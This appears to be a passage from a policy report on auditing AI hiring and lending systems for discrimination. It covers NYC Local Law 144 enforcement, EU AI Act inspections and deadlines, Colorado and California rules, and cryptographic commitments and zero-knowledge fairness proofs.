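The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city received only two complaints in those two years. The comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, and only three reached the right agency.

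Timko and Schmidt give a fuller account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI Consulting, a firm that sells these audits. One test caller was told to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law. The city also checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations at the same companies, over issues such as the auditor's independence and the data.

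The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, but declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. This refusal is the most damaging, because rejected applicants rarely know enough to complain. The comptroller says that the law allows the city to investigate proactively, whereas Wright and colleagues say that it gives the city no power to do so. Even if they are right, the city needs no special power to read employers' websites and check that they have posted a new audit since last year's.

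| Problem | Main source | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decide whether the law covers them | Law | Cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants |
| Audits can rely on other employers' data | Law | Require the employer's own figures where it has enough |
| Scoring audits ignore the real threshold | Law | Publish rates at the employer's own threshold |
| Audits omit age and disability | Law | Add them, with ways to collect the data |
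| Nobody keeps a public register of audits | Law | Make employers file audits with the city |
| Complaints go to the wrong agency | Enforcement | Train helpline staff and track each complaint |
| The city misses faults in published audits | Enforcement | Have technical staff review them |
| Employers let audits expire | Enforcement | Check the dates every year |

Better enforcement would therefore produce more audits, but not much better ones. Even so, a published ratio can give a rejected applicant a specific figure to cite in a complaint. The plaintiffs suing Workday spent years trying to get similar figures, but a claim of privilege prevented them. An audit under this law would not have helped their main claim, however, which concerns age.

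### Inspections under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act relies more on inspection than on publication. The provider (developer) of a high-risk system, such as most hiring or credit-scoring software, normally assesses the system itself. The provider must keep evidence that the national regulator responsible for the system, called a market surveillance authority, can examine.

| Evidence | What the Act requires | Weakness in a discrimination case |
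|---|---|---|
| Logs | The system records events automatically, and providers and deployers keep the logs they control for at least six months | Logs need not show an applicant's sex or ethnicity |
| Documentation | The provider describes the design, the goal of the model, the origin and labelling of the data, and its tests, including for discriminatory effects, and keeps this for ten years | The provider writes it |
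| Data | The authority gets full access to the training, validation and test data | The data may not cover a deployer's actual applicants |
| Source code | The authority can demand it if it needs the code to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient | The code may explain little about a learned model |

The documentation would have been valuable in the American health-care case because it would have recorded that the model predicted costs, and perhaps why the developer chose them. The minimum period for keeping logs is much too short. French workers, for instance, have five years to bring a discrimination claim, and a company that kept its logs only for the minimum period would have deleted the evidence before that time ran out.

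Inspectors must keep trade secrets and source code confidential. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. This largely answers the objection that inspection exposes a provider's secrets to its competitors. But the duty of confidentiality can also keep the evidence from a claimant, who may complain to the authority but has no right to read the provider's file.

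Public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain an automated system's documentation when they need it for their work. If the documentation isn't enough to tell whether the system discriminates, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. For example, such a body could have a hiring tool score matched applications without taking a copy of the model.

### Which European rules apply in December 2026

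Most of these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July, in the same amendments that widened permission to use sensitive data for bias testing. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains the new dates, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists the main systems affected.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
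|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | In force since February 2025 |
| Bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Permission to use sensitive data to detect bias | In force since 27 July 2026 |
| Logging, documentation and other duties for high-risk uses such as employment, education and law enforcement | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
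| The same duties for AI safety components in regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The postponement seems to leave the inspection powers formally in force, but for now an authority that asks for a hiring tool's logs and documentation may find that the vendor had no duty under the Act to create them. When the duties start to apply in December 2027, they will not cover a tool already on the market unless its design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems have a separate deadline. Vendors therefore have some incentive to launch early and change little. Equality law and the GDPR apply throughout.

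### Colorado and California

Colorado has also weakened its rules, replacing its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before it took effect. The act would have required companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess the impact of high-risk systems. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that it also drops impact assessments. According to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, the remaining requirements are mainly for transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review.

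The new law will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in which automated tools "materially influence" the outcome. The attorney general must adopt rules on disclosure by the same date (Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*). A pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the start (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

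California's employment regulations are already in force and probably help claimants more. Employers must keep the data from their automated decision systems for four years, whereas the AI Act's minimum for logs is six months. The regulations don't require a bias audit, but they make the quality of an employer's testing, or the lack of any testing, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. An employer that cites its tests in its defense will usually have to show the results. Ordinary discrimination law still applies in both states, but unlike New York City, neither requires employers to publish selection rates by group.

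### Secure rooms, sealed hardware and commitments

Inspectors can examine a model without taking it away. American courts already let experts read source code on an offline computer in a locked room, and the same arrangement can work for a model if the expert may run test cases and leave with only the results. The company faces little risk of a leak, but everyone else has to trust the expert because they can't repeat the tests.

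Some processors offer a digital version of the locked room. The company loads its model and data into a sealed part of the processor called an enclave, which runs an agreed test and produces a signed statement identifying the program it ran. Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) note in *ZK-SR117* that this is almost as fast as ordinary computing, but that the examiner has to trust the hardware manufacturer. Researchers have broken into such enclaves, including Intel's.

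Any inspection also needs a way to establish which model the inspector examined. A commitment does this with little computation. The company puts the model file and a secret random number through a formula that produces a short string, then gives the string to the auditor. The string doesn't reveal the model, and the company can't find a different model that produces the same string. In a dispute two years later, the company can show the file and the random number to a court's expert, who repeats the calculation. If the strings differ, the file is not the model that the auditor tested.

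Regulators should require commitments even if they never use more elaborate cryptography. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits, because the reports gave no version number. A commitment alone doesn't prove that the company used the same model on a particular applicant, so the log entry for her score should include the commitment too.

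### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof lets you convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. She holds them behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You tell her whether she swapped them, and you both repeat this 20 times. If the balls were identical, you would have to guess, and the chance of guessing right every time would be less than one in a million. Your correct answers therefore convince her that the balls differ, but she doesn't learn which is red.

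Cryptographers can do something similar with calculations. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, built a system that proves a limit on the gap between two groups' average scores:

1. The company commits to the model's weights and publishes the commitment.
2. Someone supplies two public figures for each input, perhaps from census data. The first is the difference between the two groups' averages (*δ*). The second is the furthest that anyone's value lies from their own group's average (*Δ*).
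3. The company's computer combines these figures with the secret weights to calculate the largest possible gap.
4. It generates a proof that it did the calculation correctly and used the committed weights.
5. Anyone can check the proof. They learn the limit and the model's general structure, but not its weights.

For logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, the limit is:

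*¼ × |Σ wᵢδᵢ| + ½ × Σ |wᵢ|Δᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight on input *i*. The first part measures how much the groups' scores differ because their average inputs differ. The second part allows for differences between people in the same group.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on a laptop, using a neural network with 47 million parameters. Generating the 1,175-megabyte proof took 343 seconds, and checking it took 16 seconds. For a small logistic regression, generating the proof took three milliseconds. The system is fast because it does no calculations for individual applicants. Zhang and colleagues report that a rival method that checks individual decisions would need an estimated 115 days for a model of similar size.

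The limit is too loose to be much use. For example, a model might have two inputs with weights of 1 and 2. The groups' averages on these inputs differ by 0.1 and 0.05 in the same direction, and the furthest values lie 0.6 and 0.7 from their group's average. The first part of the formula then comes to 0.05 and the second to 1.0, so the proof guarantees only that the gap is at most 105 percentage points, when no gap can exceed 100.

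The same thing happened in the experiments, where the models' actual gaps ranged from 0 to 25 percentage points but every limit exceeded 100. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using the limits to compare models with the same structure. Even that comparison can mislead. Between two of their neural networks, the gap fell from 9.5 points to 0.7, while the limit fell only from 5,700 points to 5,480.

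The formula also concerns average scores, but a disparate impact case usually starts with selection rates. In the earlier example of part-time work, the threshold turned a 7.5-point gap in average scores into a 60-point gap in interview rates.

### Proving the gap on real decisions

Uddin and colleagues proved a more useful figure, the gap between approval rates for white and non-white applicants, for a much smaller model. They trained the model, a logistic regression with four inputs, on American mortgage records from 2022. They split 32,768 records into 32 batches because adding everything up at once produced numbers too large for their software. Each proof took less than four seconds, and all 32 took about two minutes. The combined result was within 0.3 percentage points of the true gap in the larger set of records they had kept for testing.

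A bank could choose records that make its model look good. To prevent this, Uddin and colleagues propose that the bank first commit to its complete file, perhaps the mortgage data it already reports to regulators. An examiner would then issue a random number that determines which records go into the sample. Their experiment did not include this commitment, so it proved the gap in a given set of records but not that the set was complete. Their software also couldn't handle gradient-boosted trees, a type of model lenders often use.

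*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) proposes checking real decisions to address the problem of selective data. The company proves that its model meets a fairness limit on test data, then uses the model to answer applicants. The auditor receives a cryptographic commitment for each answer and later checks a sample. About 7,600 checks can be enough for a million answers. Applicants wait less than a quarter of a second longer, because the company does the slow part afterwards. This is the most promising design for discrimination cases because its figures cover people the model actually assessed, but using it with large models still takes a great deal of computation.

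### What a proof cannot certify

A proof establishes that a company did a calculation correctly, but the result can still be misleading. If a lender's file contains false incomes, for example, the proof will be valid for those false incomes. Uddin and colleagues came across this problem by accident when their calculation treated a placeholder code in a mortgage file as a real value, which distorted the gap until they cleaned the data. A commitment would only have prevented them from changing the faulty file later.

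The proof also depends on records or estimates of group membership, so missing data causes the same difficulties as in the New York audits. A system may behave differently under audit than in ordinary use.

Someone still has to choose which measure the proof uses. A company could prove that its approval rates for two groups differ by less than five percentage points when the rates are 6% and 2%, a ratio of 0.33. It could also prove that the gap disappears after allowing for postcode, when the dispute is about whether postcode should count. A pass-or-fail proof is particularly unhelpful in Europe, where courts have no fixed threshold and would need the actual figures.

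No calculation can establish that an employer's aim is legitimate or that the harm is proportionate. A proof could confirm that a score predicts job performance, but not that supervisors rated that performance fairly. It could also show that the employer compared 60 models, but not that these were suitable models to test when looking for a less discriminatory one.

A proof is therefore best suited to confirming a figure that both sides have already agreed to measure. It would work well for a settlement like Meta's, which defines the gap and the permitted limit. A court that is still deciding what to measure would learn more from an expert who examines the model in a secure room and can change the test after seeing the first result.

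### What each level of access can answer

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that Local Law 144 leaves the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. That choice should depend on the legal question. The table assumes that the decision records include group labels and that full access includes the training data and permission to run and retrain the model.

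| Legal question | Queries | Decision records | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the protected characteristic change this result? | Yes, if the tester can vary it | Only by comparing similar people | Yes, including through proxies |
| Does one group do worse? | Only with realistic applications | Yes | Only with applicants' data |
| Which practice or feature causes the gap? | For features the tester can vary | Often, for separate stages of a process | Usually |
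| Does the score predict what the deployer needs? | No | If the records include later outcomes | Only with reliable outcomes |
| Is there a less discriminatory alternative? | Rarely | Perhaps a different threshold or rule | Often, by building and testing one |
| Did anyone intend the result? | No | Rarely | Rarely, without memos or testimony |

Queries take few resources and can produce strong evidence of direct discrimination, but Franzese and colleagues warn that a company may blame the result on an overlooked bug. Full access to the model makes that excuse easier to test, but applicant records are sometimes more valuable. A regulator needs them to calculate selection rates, even if it has all the code. A claimant with labelled records can often establish the first step of a disparate impact or indirect discrimination case without knowing anything about the model.
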